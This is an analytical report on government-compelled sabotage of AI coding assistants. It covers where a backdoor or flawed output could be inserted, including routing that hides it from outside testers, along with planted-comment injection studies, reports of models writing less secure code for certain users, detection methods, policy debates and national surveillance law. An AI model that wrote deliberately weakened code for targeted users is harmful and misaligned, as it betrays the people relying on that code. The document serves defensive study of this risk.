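# Government-compelled sabotage of AI coding assistants and how users could detect it

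## What compelled sabotage of a coding assistant would involve

AI coding assistants write software from requests in ordinary language. A government could order a company operating in its country to make its assistant write flawed code for chosen users and correct code for everyone else. Suppose a thousand programmers ask the same assistant for a login system. Nearly all of them get sound code, but one works for a contractor to another country's foreign ministry and gets code that doesn't check whether a password-reset link belongs to the person who clicks on it. The login page works and the tests pass, but anyone who knows about the missing check can take over an official's account. No such case is publicly known.

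Compelled sabotage here means that a provider deliberately weakens its product's output under a government order. The provider is the company that trains a model or serves it to users. The contractor and the ministry are both downstream users, since they use the assistant's code, or software containing that code, without controlling the model. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit, whether or not someone put it there deliberately. A backdoor is hidden behaviour or hidden access that someone deliberately places in a product. A backdoor in a model activates only when the context contains its trigger, which could be a feature such as the user's identity, country or project.

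### Where a provider could change the code

A coding assistant is built around a language model, a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the model continues text and code well. The model writes code piece by piece, each time using all the text so far to compute what is likely to come next. *Hidden in the Comments* (Munir, Quinzan and Roberts, 2026) distinguishes this model from the assistant, which is the whole product around it, including standing instructions, a component that gathers relevant files, a connection to the programmer's editor and sometimes a filter on suggestions. In the paper's notation, the assistant draws its code from a distribution π(· | D ∪ U), where D is what the developer wrote and U is everything from elsewhere, such as imported files and pasted snippets. The model receives D and U as one stretch of text, with nothing that reliably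 marks which is which.

*Beware EviLLM* (Ryu, Chung and colleagues, 2026) follows a request through a web-based assistant. The browser sends the request to the provider's service, which adds text specific to the account. The model then writes the code, which returns through the browser to the programmer, who looks it over and copies it into an editor. Agentic assistants read the project and edit the files themselves, then give a person the finished change to review.

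A provider could alter the outcome at four places on this route, and different people could see the change at each.

Training could put a backdoor into a model's weights, and the backdoor would then be present wherever the model ran. Many assistants use a hosted model, which runs on someone else's servers and can be changed by the operator without the user's knowledge. Only staff with access can examine its weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and inspect it, though billions of numbers can't be read like source code. People outside the provider also shape a model's weights. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traces the models and datasets behind four language models and finds that 75–82% of the verified dependencies came from outside the developer's organisation, many of them through data that another model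 had generated, filtered or rewritten.

The hidden instructions are easier to change than the model itself. The service puts text called the system prompt before each user's request, and a company that builds its own product on the model can add more. One sentence there could weaken the code for some requests without any retraining, and deleting it would restore the assistant. The service's operators can read this text, but users normally can't unless the provider publishes it. Even instructions that users write themselves stay mostly out of view. Ryu and colleagues found that, as of June 2025, ChatGPT did not display an account's custom instructions during normal use and sent no notice when someone changed them. When the researchers tampered with those instructions in an experiment, 7 of 8 participants missed the vulnerabilities in the resulting code. The sample was tiny, but the participants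 had experience in programming and security.

Sabotage could also take place on the server that selects which model answers a request. The model name in a product's menu may not refer to one fixed model. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists model names that point to changing versions, routers that choose between submodels, and safety filters and tool policies, all outside the user's direct control. In October 2026, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, launched Copilot Fusion, which picks a model or a mix of models for each step of a coding task (Constantin, *GitHub Universe*, 2026). Providers ordinarily route requests to manage cost and speed. But an operator, who alone would see the full routing decision, could use the same system to send one customer's requests to a weakened model while everyone else, including outside testers, reached the sound one.

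The last place is the program on the user's machine, such as an editor extension, a command-line tool or a page in the browser. It could alter the user's request before sending it, or alter the code that comes back. Users can inspect this part most easily, because the file is on their own disk and a specialist can take it apart or compare it with another customer's copy. However, the comparison has to keep up with frequent releases. Sandelin (2026), in *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?*, notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gets several updates a week. Sandelin, who works on AI at a NATO agency, also describes how an outsider inserted a destructive instruction into the official Amazon Q Developer extension in July 2025. The extension had more than 964,000 installations. The tampered version stayed public for two days and did no damage only because the attacker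 had made a syntax error.

The location of the change also limits what can trigger it. A backdoor in the weights can respond only to what reaches the model as input, such as a ministry's name in a file or the language of a comment. Sabotage on the server can also depend on the account, the billing address, or the network the request comes from. A tester who copied all of the contractor's files but logged in from another account might therefore get good code.

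### Five causes of the same flaw

Suppose the ministry's security staff discover that the check is missing. A government may have ordered the provider to arrange the omission, or the provider may have agreed to it without an order, out of sympathy or for payment.

Someone may also have infiltrated the company and acted without its management's knowledge. The best-known recent infiltration was of a volunteer project, XZ Utils, a compression library that is part of nearly every Linux system. An attacker spent more than two years earning its maintainers' trust and then planted a backdoor in it. According to Sandelin, a Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because some connections took half a second too long.

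An outsider without inside access to the provider could have planted text in the assistant's context, the material it reads before writing. Munir and colleagues measured how well this works on ten open-weight models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. When a code comment contained an insecure instruction, 77.4–92.3% of the models' completions had a weakness of medium or higher severity, compared with 1.7–5.1% in ordinary tasks. The two sets of tasks differed in more than the planted comment, so the gap doesn't isolate the comment's effect, but the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The researchers tested neither closed models nor complete assistants.

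Those ordinary tasks also show the remaining cause, which is that models write insecure code by accident. In 2022 work that Munir and colleagues cite, about 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions contained weaknesses. The researchers had chosen situations relevant to security, which raised the figure, and they tested a much older assistant.

The missing check looks the same in all five histories. Sandelin points out that generated code carries no watermark or signature, so a reader cannot tell whether a person or a machine wrote it. An order and a bribe are even harder to tell apart, because either would lead the same engineers to make the same change, and studying the code cannot favour one explanation over the other. Company correspondence, access logs, payment records or court files could distinguish them. Planted text could be identified from a copy of the assistant's input at the time it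 generated the code, if anyone kept one.

A flaw can still be some evidence of intent. Suppose this check goes missing in 3% of attempts by accident and in 90% under sabotage, roughly the contrast Munir and colleagues measured between ordinary and manipulated tasks. Finding it missing once then multiplies the odds of sabotage by 30. If the odds beforehand were 1 to 100,000 (an invented figure, since nobody has measured one), they rise to about 1 to 3,300, and accident remains far more likely. Four such flaws in four independent tasks would raise the odds to about 8 to 1 in favour of sabotage.

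Real flaws are seldom independent, though, because a model that has learned an insecure habit repeats it for every user. A careful saboteur would also insert flaws much less often than nine times in ten, which would make each flaw weaker evidence of sabotage. A better test is therefore whether other users who make the same request get the same flaw.

### The threat model

Security researchers describe this sort of attack with a threat model, which states what the adversary wants, what the adversary can do and what the analysis assumes. Ryu and colleagues assume that the provider is honest but vulnerable. They call a malicious provider an unconventional threat and consider ordinary criminals more realistic. That is surely right for most users, given the steady criminal trade in stolen passwords and malicious browser extensions. Compelled sabotage breaks the assumption that the provider is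 honest, and it has six parts.

| Part | In the login example | Other forms it could take |
|---|---|---|
| Who orders | The government of the provider's home country | Any state where the provider has staff, servers or money |
| Who carries it out | A few of the provider's engineers | Staff of a company that serves another firm's model |
| Who is the target | A foreign ministry, through its contractor | One company, an industry, all users in a country |
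| What the trigger is | The contractor's name in the project files | An account, a network address, a language, a subject |
| Who can exploit the flaw | The government that gave the order | Anyone else who finds it |
| What the downstream user can observe | The code it receives and the program on its own machine | The weights too, if the model is open-weight |

Whether a government may lawfully order the sabotage of a coding assistant varies by country. The resulting flaw could harm that government as well as the intended victim. Rival intelligence services and thieves can also exploit a missing check in a login page, and the government's own offices may run software from the contractor that built the page.

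Whether downstream users can detect sabotage depends on what they can observe. A single customer sees only one stream of code and has nothing to compare it with, but there are ways to get a comparison. A paired-prompt test gives one model the same task many times, changes one detail of the context, and compares how secure the code is; the security company CrowdStrike and the consulting firm Booz Allen have both tested deployed assistants. In differential testing, the user gives one task to several independent systems and investigates where their results differ. A provenance record, which is usually signed, shows who or what produced a piece of software and by what steps.

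### How much software is within reach

Estimates of how much code AI writes vary widely, mainly because they count different things. *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), from the programming-tools company JetBrains, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July about their previous month's work. On average, they said agents had written about 47% of their code outright, while they had written 38% with some AI help and 27% entirely themselves. These averages add up to more than 100% because the answers came in ranges. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) gives a lower estimate, based on developers' own reports at more than 500 organisations in the first quarter of the year.

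Coding agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). Pull requests are proposed changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject, so the figure doesn't measure lines of code. GitHub treats it as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects.

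Estimates of AI use based on traces in public code depend heavily on which projects are examined. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much!*, found signs of coding agents in at least 72% of the recently created GitHub projects in their sample, against 26% of older ones. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) attributes only 6.7% of individual changes in the projects it covers to AI in March 2026, up from 1.6% three months earlier. Many agents leave no visible trace, so the low figure is weak evidence of actual use. AI's share of professional code in mid-2026 seems to be between a third and a half, with less in C and C++, whose programmers still write 38% of their code by hand according to the JetBrains survey.

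Products far outnumber the companies that could receive an order with wide effect. *When the Model Retires* (2026) describes paid access to a commercial model over the internet as the dominant arrangement for applications in production. SaaStr's *The builders economy* (2026) summarises a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ, in which 80% of companies building AI products used the leading laboratories' models this way, down from 85%, and 40% used open models, up from 37%. Many used both. These figures cover all kinds of AI products, and some sellers do not disclose which model they use.

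Coding tools look at least as concentrated. Sandelin estimates that nearly all of them run on three or four underlying models. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83% of the visible agent output on public GitHub to Claude Code as of 1 December, but it counts different tools in different units, so the exact share deserves little weight. A ministry that bans AI assistants from its own offices is still exposed through its contractors' software, which depends on open-source libraries whose volunteer maintainers use the same few models.

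## Four views of the danger and the right response

People who write about compelled sabotage mostly disagree about how to act on a suspicion. Some would keep out every provider that answers to a rival government. Others think training side effects or weak tests explain the worrying results published so far better than sabotage does. Some security specialists would trust no provider and check all code the same way, and some companies already run models whose weights they hold themselves. One person can hold several of these views. For example, the American congressmen who compare Chinese models with Huawei's telephone equipment also want companies to have more American-made open-weight models.

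### Exclude providers that answer to a rival government

The case for exclusion is that a ministry can find out which government has power over a company, even though it can't tell from a missing security check whether an engineer left it out on purpose. If that government is hostile and the company couldn't refuse an order, the honesty of the company's staff offers little protection. A ministry that waits for proof of sabotage may be running the flawed code by the time it gets it.

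Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) gives the fullest American version of the argument. The firm wants the United States to "default-block Chinese and other untrusted AI models" from government systems and critical infrastructure. In its tests, three of four Chinese models wrote less secure code when the user seemed to work for the US government, but it concedes that "we do not have proof" of intent. Its recommendation doesn't depend on such proof because it places the burden on suppliers and would keep out models that "cannot be proven trustworthy and reliable." Nobody can yet prove any large model trustworthy, so that standard would also exclude American models if applied evenly. The argument therefore depends mostly on the models' country of origin. Help Net Security, in *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, notes that Booz Allen sells AI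 evaluation services and government technology work.

Advocates most often cite the precedent of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone-network equipment. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), another House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen see the same pattern with DJI's drones, and say that in each case the warning came early and the response came "far too late."

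The House committees expect AI models to be harder to remove than radios, because anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees found that this became public only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch models almost immediately for most of its other uses.

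Given DoorDash's answer, the comparison with Huawei seems strained for ordinary business uses, but it fits coding assistants better. Code stays in a product after the assistant that wrote it is removed, so a late ban would leave the old flaws in place. Booz Allen calls such code "untraceable and unmitigable" once it is part of a delivered system.

Advocates of a ban also doubt that buyers will protect themselves. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost", as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The buyer saves money immediately, but much of the damage from a flaw would fall on its customers.

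Chinese institutions exclude American products in much the same way. According to Booz Allen, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, must approve every generative AI service accessible in the country and has approved no leading American model. Booz Allen therefore argues that an American block would be "symmetric". In July 2026, China's National Vulnerability Database warned of "security backdoor vulnerabilities" in Claude Code, a description that Anthropic disputes. eWeek's *China's Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) reports that two days after the warning, Alibaba barred its employees from using Anthropic's products and directed them to its own coding platform, Qoder. A Chinese company could apply Booz Allen's reasoning to Claude almost unchanged, since Claude is a closed model from a company subject to a rival government's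 law.

In Europe, the worry extends to the United States, an ally. Tom Uren's newsletter article *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (2025) mentions a letter in which a sizeable group of EU lawmakers urged the European Parliament to replace Microsoft's software with European alternatives, after what Uren calls "recent U.S. bullying tactics". The letter concerned dependence on American technology in general rather than flawed code. MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* quotes a letter to Anysphere in which American lawmakers expressed a similar fear about software that would "come to depend on models developed by PRC-linked laboratories". Europeans who took the fear as seriously would have to give up far more, because so many of the leading models are American or Chinese.

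### Deliberate sabotage has not been shown

Uren was discussing a CrowdStrike study, which found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. He called the result "genuinely concerning" but suspected CrowdStrike of selecting the most striking cases. For example, it gave a figure for an industrial control system in Tibet but none for Tibet in general, Taiwan or Hong Kong.

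CrowdStrike itself thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to sabotage anyone. It suggested the cause was a side effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave a certain way in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so developers train their models to give approved answers about groups such as Falun Gong, a banned religious movement. Because the same weights handle politics and programming, a model that has learned to link a group's name with bad things may write worse code for that group, even if nobody at the company planned or noticed this.

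If the weaknesses are a side effect, they should appear around political taboos, even in requests of no intelligence value, and they may be clumsy. DeepSeek sometimes refused outright to help Falun Gong. A saboteur would be unlikely to want that, because a refusal sends the customer to another assistant. Sabotage should instead be concentrated on valuable targets. But governments also spy on the groups they censor, so a weakness that appears only for Uyghur organisations would fit both explanations.

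Weak measurement could produce a similar result even if there were no real effect. Suppose a laboratory tests four models with 25 descriptions of the user each, and reports any difference large enough to arise by chance only 5% of the time. If none of the models treats any user differently, the laboratory should expect about five alarming results from its 100 comparisons. A description can also change the task. A model told it is working for a government agency may write a longer program with more features, which leaves more places for a mistake.

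Someone can doubt that the sabotage was intentional and still advise against using the product. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, said CrowdStrike's work showed that the Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security". Uren thought this "not entirely justified" on narrow technical grounds, but he also thought a company in corporate America would have to be brave to use DeepSeek when so many other models were available. He concluded that companies should test the assistant they mean to use in their own setting, because any model may have its own trigger words. He also cited an American example, Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, which had rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James.

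### The argument from incentives

Sceptics can also argue that sabotage would not be worthwhile for the government that ordered it. An intelligence service that wants to get into the foreign ministry's systems can instead search the contractor's code for flaws the assistant left by accident, or steal an employee's password. AI keeps making that search easier. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China cite a September 2026 report that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu can independently build complete exploits, which are working attacks on a software flaw.

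Sabotage would also put a national champion at risk, a company that a state promotes to represent it abroad. The committees themselves report that China's State Council wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and that state funds help developers sell below cost. Proof that one of those developers had sabotaged foreign customers would waste much of that investment. American companies that sell AI around the world have at least as much to lose.

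A simple inequality sets out the bargain. Let V be the value of the access that sabotage would bring and W the value of what the service could get by its best other route, each after costs. Let d be the chance that someone discovers the sabotage, a the chance that customers then blame the provider or its government, and L the loss if they do. The order is worth giving only if

V − W > d × a × L.

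With invented figures of 10% for d, 50% for a and $20 billion for L, the expected loss is $1 billion. Access to one ministry's accounts is unlikely to be worth $1 billion more than what ordinary hacking would bring.

The reply is that scale could raise V and deniability could lower a. Sandelin points out that the XZ Utils attacker worked for thirty months to compromise one library, whereas a compromised model would simultaneously affect the work of every developer who used it. Sandelin is writing about poisoned training data, but a government order would reach as many people. And since an ordered flaw looks like an accidental one, the provider could call it a bug and apologise. If that cut a to 5%, the expected loss would fall to $100 million.

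A government would struggle to get both advantages in full. If it put flaws in everyone's code, researchers everywhere could notice them, which raises d. Targeting one contractor would make the flaws easier to hide but bring in much less. Deniability may protect a provider less than it seems to, because customers leave on suspicion, as Alibaba reportedly did when it dropped Claude Code over a disputed warning.

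But the inequality treats a government as a single decision-maker that carefully weighs all its gains and losses, which probably makes sabotage look less likely than it is. The intelligence service would gain the access while the company and the trade ministry bore the loss, and a government preparing for war might not care about export sales. The argument from incentives is therefore strongest against routine sabotage in peacetime and much weaker against a capability that a state prepares and saves for a crisis.

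### Trust no provider and check all code

Other security specialists think the provider's nationality is the wrong thing to examine. A government order is only one way the same flaw can get into a program, and excluding Chinese companies would not stop an infiltrator at a company in California. Checking the code itself could in principle catch the flaw whatever its cause.

Sandelin adds that bans on AI-written code can't work. Such code still arrives through suppliers and open-source libraries. Developers who ignore a ban also finish sooner, and their managers praise and promote them for it. The organisation then has as much AI-written code as before, but without logs or special review. "A ban that cannot be enforced does not reduce risk," Sandelin writes. He is discussing a ban on all AI-written code, but a ban on one country's models has much the same problem, since a contractor's finished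 program rarely shows whether Qwen or Claude wrote it.

Sandelin would rather spend the effort on checking. One model should review another's code, because a model reviewing its own code has the same blind spots it had when writing it. Buyers should demand that suppliers provide records of which tool produced which code. Even incomplete records would help if a model turned out to be compromised, since investigators would have less code to search. Managers should tell human reviewers to look for security flaws in particular, and someone should monitor how programs behave while running. Sandelin calls these measures mitigations and claims only that they are "better than nothing".

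CNAS, a Washington think tank, wants governments to do more of the checking, though only for Chinese systems (CNAS, 2026). It recommends that the US Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release, and set out good security testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. Three days is enough to run standard tests, but probably not to find a carefully hidden trigger.

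Supporters of exclusion answer that checking is too unreliable to depend on. Booz Allen says traditional tools would miss the flaws it found, and Sandelin himself doubts that organisations review AI-written code properly today. If a buyer will miss much of what a saboteur plants, it makes sense to deal with fewer potential saboteurs.

### Prefer models whose weights users can hold

Companies that download a model and run it on their own machines avoid some of the danger without trusting the developer's government. The developer can't change their copy after the download or single them out by account or network. Every customer can get the same file, so a university in Brazil can study exactly the model that a ministry in Poland uses. The ministry can repeat a suspicious request on the same weights a year later. A saboteur who put a backdoor into a published model would also leave permanent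 evidence with everyone who downloaded it.

More people act on this view than argue for it publicly. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the House committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Fear of sabotage doesn't seem to have driven such choices. The executives whom Slashdot names as promoters of Chinese models, including Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, talk about lower costs.

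Critics reply that a downloaded model keeps whatever behavior it was trained to have. Booz Allen expects the largest risks to come from the weights and from the rules that guide a model's responses. A user may have a backdoored model for years without finding the backdoor. Faced with the same facts, the two House chairmen instead accept that companies want models they can download and adapt, and call for a national effort to build American ones. According to Bot Mutiny, the highest-ranked American open-weight model was tenth in the ranking the committees consulted, behind six Chinese models.

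### Bans and procurement rules in late 2026

The most prominent recent American order names a single company, DeepSeek. On 24 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told federal civilian agencies to stop buying from it and remove its products. DHS made the order public in October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the reasons, most of which concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, and Chinese law gives the state's cyber and intelligence services extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. One sentence concerns the models themselves, which "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

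The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". DHS therefore assumes that some of the danger is in the model itself, even when an American company runs it. Read broadly, the phrase could cover a program that DeepSeek only helped write, though an agency would struggle to recognise one. The order doesn't name Alibaba, whose Qwen3-Coder did worst in Booz Allen's test. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

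DHS acted under a 2018 law that grew out of its ban on Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that a federal council reviews a supplier and makes a recommendation, then DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Pentagon for defence and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* describes the law's first use, against a Swiss software company. The procedure suits companies that sell under their own names better than it suits open-weight models, which other firms can rename.

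Other American rules restrict models and engineers by country. Booz Allen reports that the Pentagon and some other agencies already bar employees and contractors from using Chinese models on government systems. Dudley and Burke (2025) report in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* that in December 2025 Congress barred engineers in China and other adversarial countries from servicing sensitive Pentagon cloud systems, after Microsoft had used China-based engineers for such work for nearly a decade. Microsoft is an American provider, but lawmakers are concerned that some of its staff live where another government could pressure them.

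Most of the early bans on DeepSeek covered government devices and networks. Virginia's governor issued one in February 2025, citing possible Chinese access to users' data and security flaws such as unencrypted transmission, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Executive Order 46 banning the use of DeepSeek AI*. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers the same month over data collection and possible leaks, and Uren lists similar bans in Australia and Taiwan. These bans protect what officials type into DeepSeek but do little about code that a contractor generates with it at its own office and delivers later.

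The House committees' proposals, not yet adopted, would close part of that gap. The committees recommend barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product.

China's approval rule rests on the assumption that the state should vet an AI service before anyone in the country uses it. According to Booz Allen, laws from 2017 and 2021 that keep Chinese data in China also effectively shut American vendors out of government work there. Yet Chinese officials object to the DeepSeek order. A foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of "overstretching" the idea of national security (Chan, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*). The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and national security a pretext,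 according to the state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*).

Sellers also restrict customers by nationality. Anthropic refuses to serve organisations majority-owned by Chinese entities, including some subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, citing national security and misuse of its models. Chan reports that in October 2026 Beijing proposed limits on exports of certain advanced AI models. A government can also act against a domestic provider. The US executive branch named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's usage restrictions, according to Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

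### Where the views part

The case for exclusion depends heavily on which governments can legally order sabotage. If a rival's law lets officials order it in secret and the buyer's own law forbids it, buying at home removes a real danger. But if most countries with large AI companies have similar powers, the buyer learns little from a supplier's nationality, and it makes more sense to check everyone's code or to hold the model's weights. Proof that no government had such a power would help the sceptics, though it wouldn't rule out informal pressure or bribes.

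Sceptics argue that fear of exposure restrains governments, and past cases can test this. Their argument would look doubtful if states had already made their own companies weaken security products sold abroad. If only rival states had done this, the case for exclusion would be stronger. If allies or the buyer's own government had done it too, the case for trusting nobody would be stronger. If spies had nearly always relied on accidental flaws instead, the record would support the sceptics.

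Tests of today's assistants could change opinions faster than legal or historical arguments. Suppose independent teams repeatedly found that one provider's assistant wrote weaker code for valuable targets, but not when requests touched on political taboos with no intelligence value. Side effects of training would then poorly explain the gap, and exclusion would look prudent even without a confession. Gaps that disappeared in repeat tests would support the sceptics.

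Secrecy matters because every view includes a guess about d, the chance of discovery. If a trigger is unreliable or too many employees must know about it, governments have good reason to avoid the method and buyers have a fair chance of catching it. A trigger that works reliably and stays hidden would make a clean test result nearly worthless, which would strengthen the case for exclusion. It would also strengthen the case for open weights, but only if the trigger uses the customer's account or network.

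The remaining disagreement is over how well checking works. If reviewing code and comparing output from different providers catch most serious flaws at a bearable cost, a ministry can use almost any assistant, and a ban mainly raises its costs. If a careful saboteur's flaws usually escape these checks, the ministry has to decide whom to trust or find a model it can examine. Open weights would then be the better choice only if examining them reveals backdoors that tests of a hosted model would miss.

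## What governments can lawfully order a provider to do

Officials could lawfully make a provider leave the check out of the contractor's login page only if the law applied to companies that provide AI models, let officials require changes to a product, allowed those changes to make the product less secure, and barred the company from telling anyone.

No publicly known order under British, Australian, Chinese or American law has required a provider to supply flawed code. Legislators wrote most of the relevant powers to let police read suspects' messages or armies obtain steel, so applying them to a coding assistant is partly guesswork. An order to hand over messages gives officials a copy of existing data, whereas compelled sabotage would change the code a customer receives, and the customer would then install the flaw and perhaps pass it on to others.

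### Britain's secret notices

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets British ministers send companies two relevant kinds of notice. A technical capability notice requires a company to maintain the ability to help with surveillance. A national security notice requires it to take whatever steps a minister considers necessary for national security. Ministers can send either notice to telecommunications operators, which the Act defines broadly enough to include providers of messaging apps and cloud storage. The provider of a hosted coding assistant would probably count too, because the assistant sends a customer's files to a server and returns code, although there seems to be no published ruling on this. A developer that only publishes model weights for others to run probably wouldn't count.

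Under the Act, a capability notice can require an operator to remove "electronic protection" that the operator has applied to communications or data. *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* let ministers require a company to "provide, modify, test, develop or maintain" equipment and systems, but exempt operators with 10,000 users or fewer from some obligations. Ministers can send these notices to companies abroad.

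Each obligation must keep the company able to help with a warrant or a demand for communications data. One kind of warrant covers "equipment interference", the Act's term for hacking, and a government lawyer might argue that a flaw in the contractor's login page would help carry out such a warrant. The Act separately requires an operator that receives a hacking warrant to take any reasonably practicable steps that officials specify. But the wording about removing protection fits a coding assistant poorly, because it concerns protection that the operator applied, and the missing check would have been part of the contractor's own program.

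National security notices are broader. Under Part 9 of the Act, they can require "any conduct" that helps an intelligence service do its work under other laws. Anything the company does to comply is "lawful for all purposes". Nothing in these clauses protects the security of the company's products. However, only operators in the United Kingdom can receive such a notice, and a Judicial Commissioner (a serving or retired senior judge) must approve it as necessary and proportionate. Ministers also can't use a notice mainly to make a company do something that needs a warrant. If writing flawed code for a target counts as hacking, as it well might, a notice alone would not be enough.

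Neither the company nor its staff may reveal that a notice exists without the minister's permission. JURIST's *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* describes criminal penalties for disclosure, but section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* provides for civil proceedings, such as an injunction. A notice lapses after two years unless the minister renews it or adds to it. A company that asks for a review needn't comply during the review, but it mustn't make changes that would reduce its ability to assist with warrants. This restriction could delay a security improvement the company had already planned.

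The best-known notice went to Apple in January 2025. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature kept the encryption keys for iCloud storage on users' devices, so Apple couldn't read their files even with a warrant. The notice required Apple to be able to read them. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain the following month and so appears to have complied, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*.

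Apple also sued in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep the whole case secret, but iClarified's *U.K. Loses Bid to Keep Apple Encryption Fight Secret* (2025) reports that the judges refused in April 2025 to hide "the bare details". That August, the US Director of National Intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for Americans' data. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the tribunal later dismissed Apple's case. Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026, which Channel Insider's *Apple Challenges New UK Demand for Access to Encrypted iCloud Data* links to a new British demand. Neither side may discuss the contents of a notice, and The Record could not establish what Apple is challenging.

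Even the scope of the original notice is known only indirectly. A tribunal document indicates that it covered iCloud users worldwide, but Computer Weekly notes that the document is based on "assumed facts", which the government has not confirmed.

The Apple case shows that a British notice can make a foreign company's product less secure for millions of people. British customers could see the change because a named feature disappeared from their settings, but a coding assistant that left out one check when writing code for one contractor would look the same as before.

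### Australia's ban on systemic weaknesses

Unlike the British law, Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 expressly forbids some orders to weaken a product. The Act created two kinds of compulsory order. A technical assistance notice requires a company to use abilities it already has, and a technical capability notice, which the Attorney-General issues, requires it to build new ones. Both can go to any company that provides an electronic service with at least one user in Australia or develops software for such a service, which covers the providers of practically every coding assistant. Officials can demand that a company modify a service, substitute one service for another or conceal covert work.

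Under Australian law, a government notice may not require a company to "implement or build a systemic weakness" into a form of electronic protection, such as encryption or authentication, or prevent the company from repairing one. A weakness is systemic if it affects "a whole class of technology", but not if the company introduces it selectively into technology connected with a particular person. The rule would therefore prohibit a backdoor for every Australian user but might allow one for a single contractor.

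Parliament narrowed this exception with another clause. A selective weakness is still unlawful if it is likely to endanger the information of anyone other than the target, for instance by creating a material risk that an unauthorised third party could access it. The flawed login page would probably be unlawful, since a thief who found the missing check could take over the accounts of officials who were not targets. It is less clear that a flaw in a program used only by the target would be. The Australian ban is therefore weakest against carefully targeted sabotage, which outsiders would also find hardest to notice.

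The Act also limits who can compel help. Police forces and the domestic security service can issue assistance notices, but the foreign intelligence service and the signals intelligence agency can only make voluntary requests. A request to sabotage a foreign ministry would most likely come from one of those two agencies, and a company could lawfully refuse it. Disclosing a notice or request without authorisation carries up to five years in prison, although companies may publish how many they have received over a period of at least six months.

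### China's duty to assist intelligence work

Suspicion of Chinese providers usually starts from the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for the help they need. Anyone who obstructs their work can be detained for up to 15 days or prosecuted. The duty clearly reaches AI companies, but the law does not list what an agency may demand. It does not mention changes to a product, or rule out changes that weaken one.

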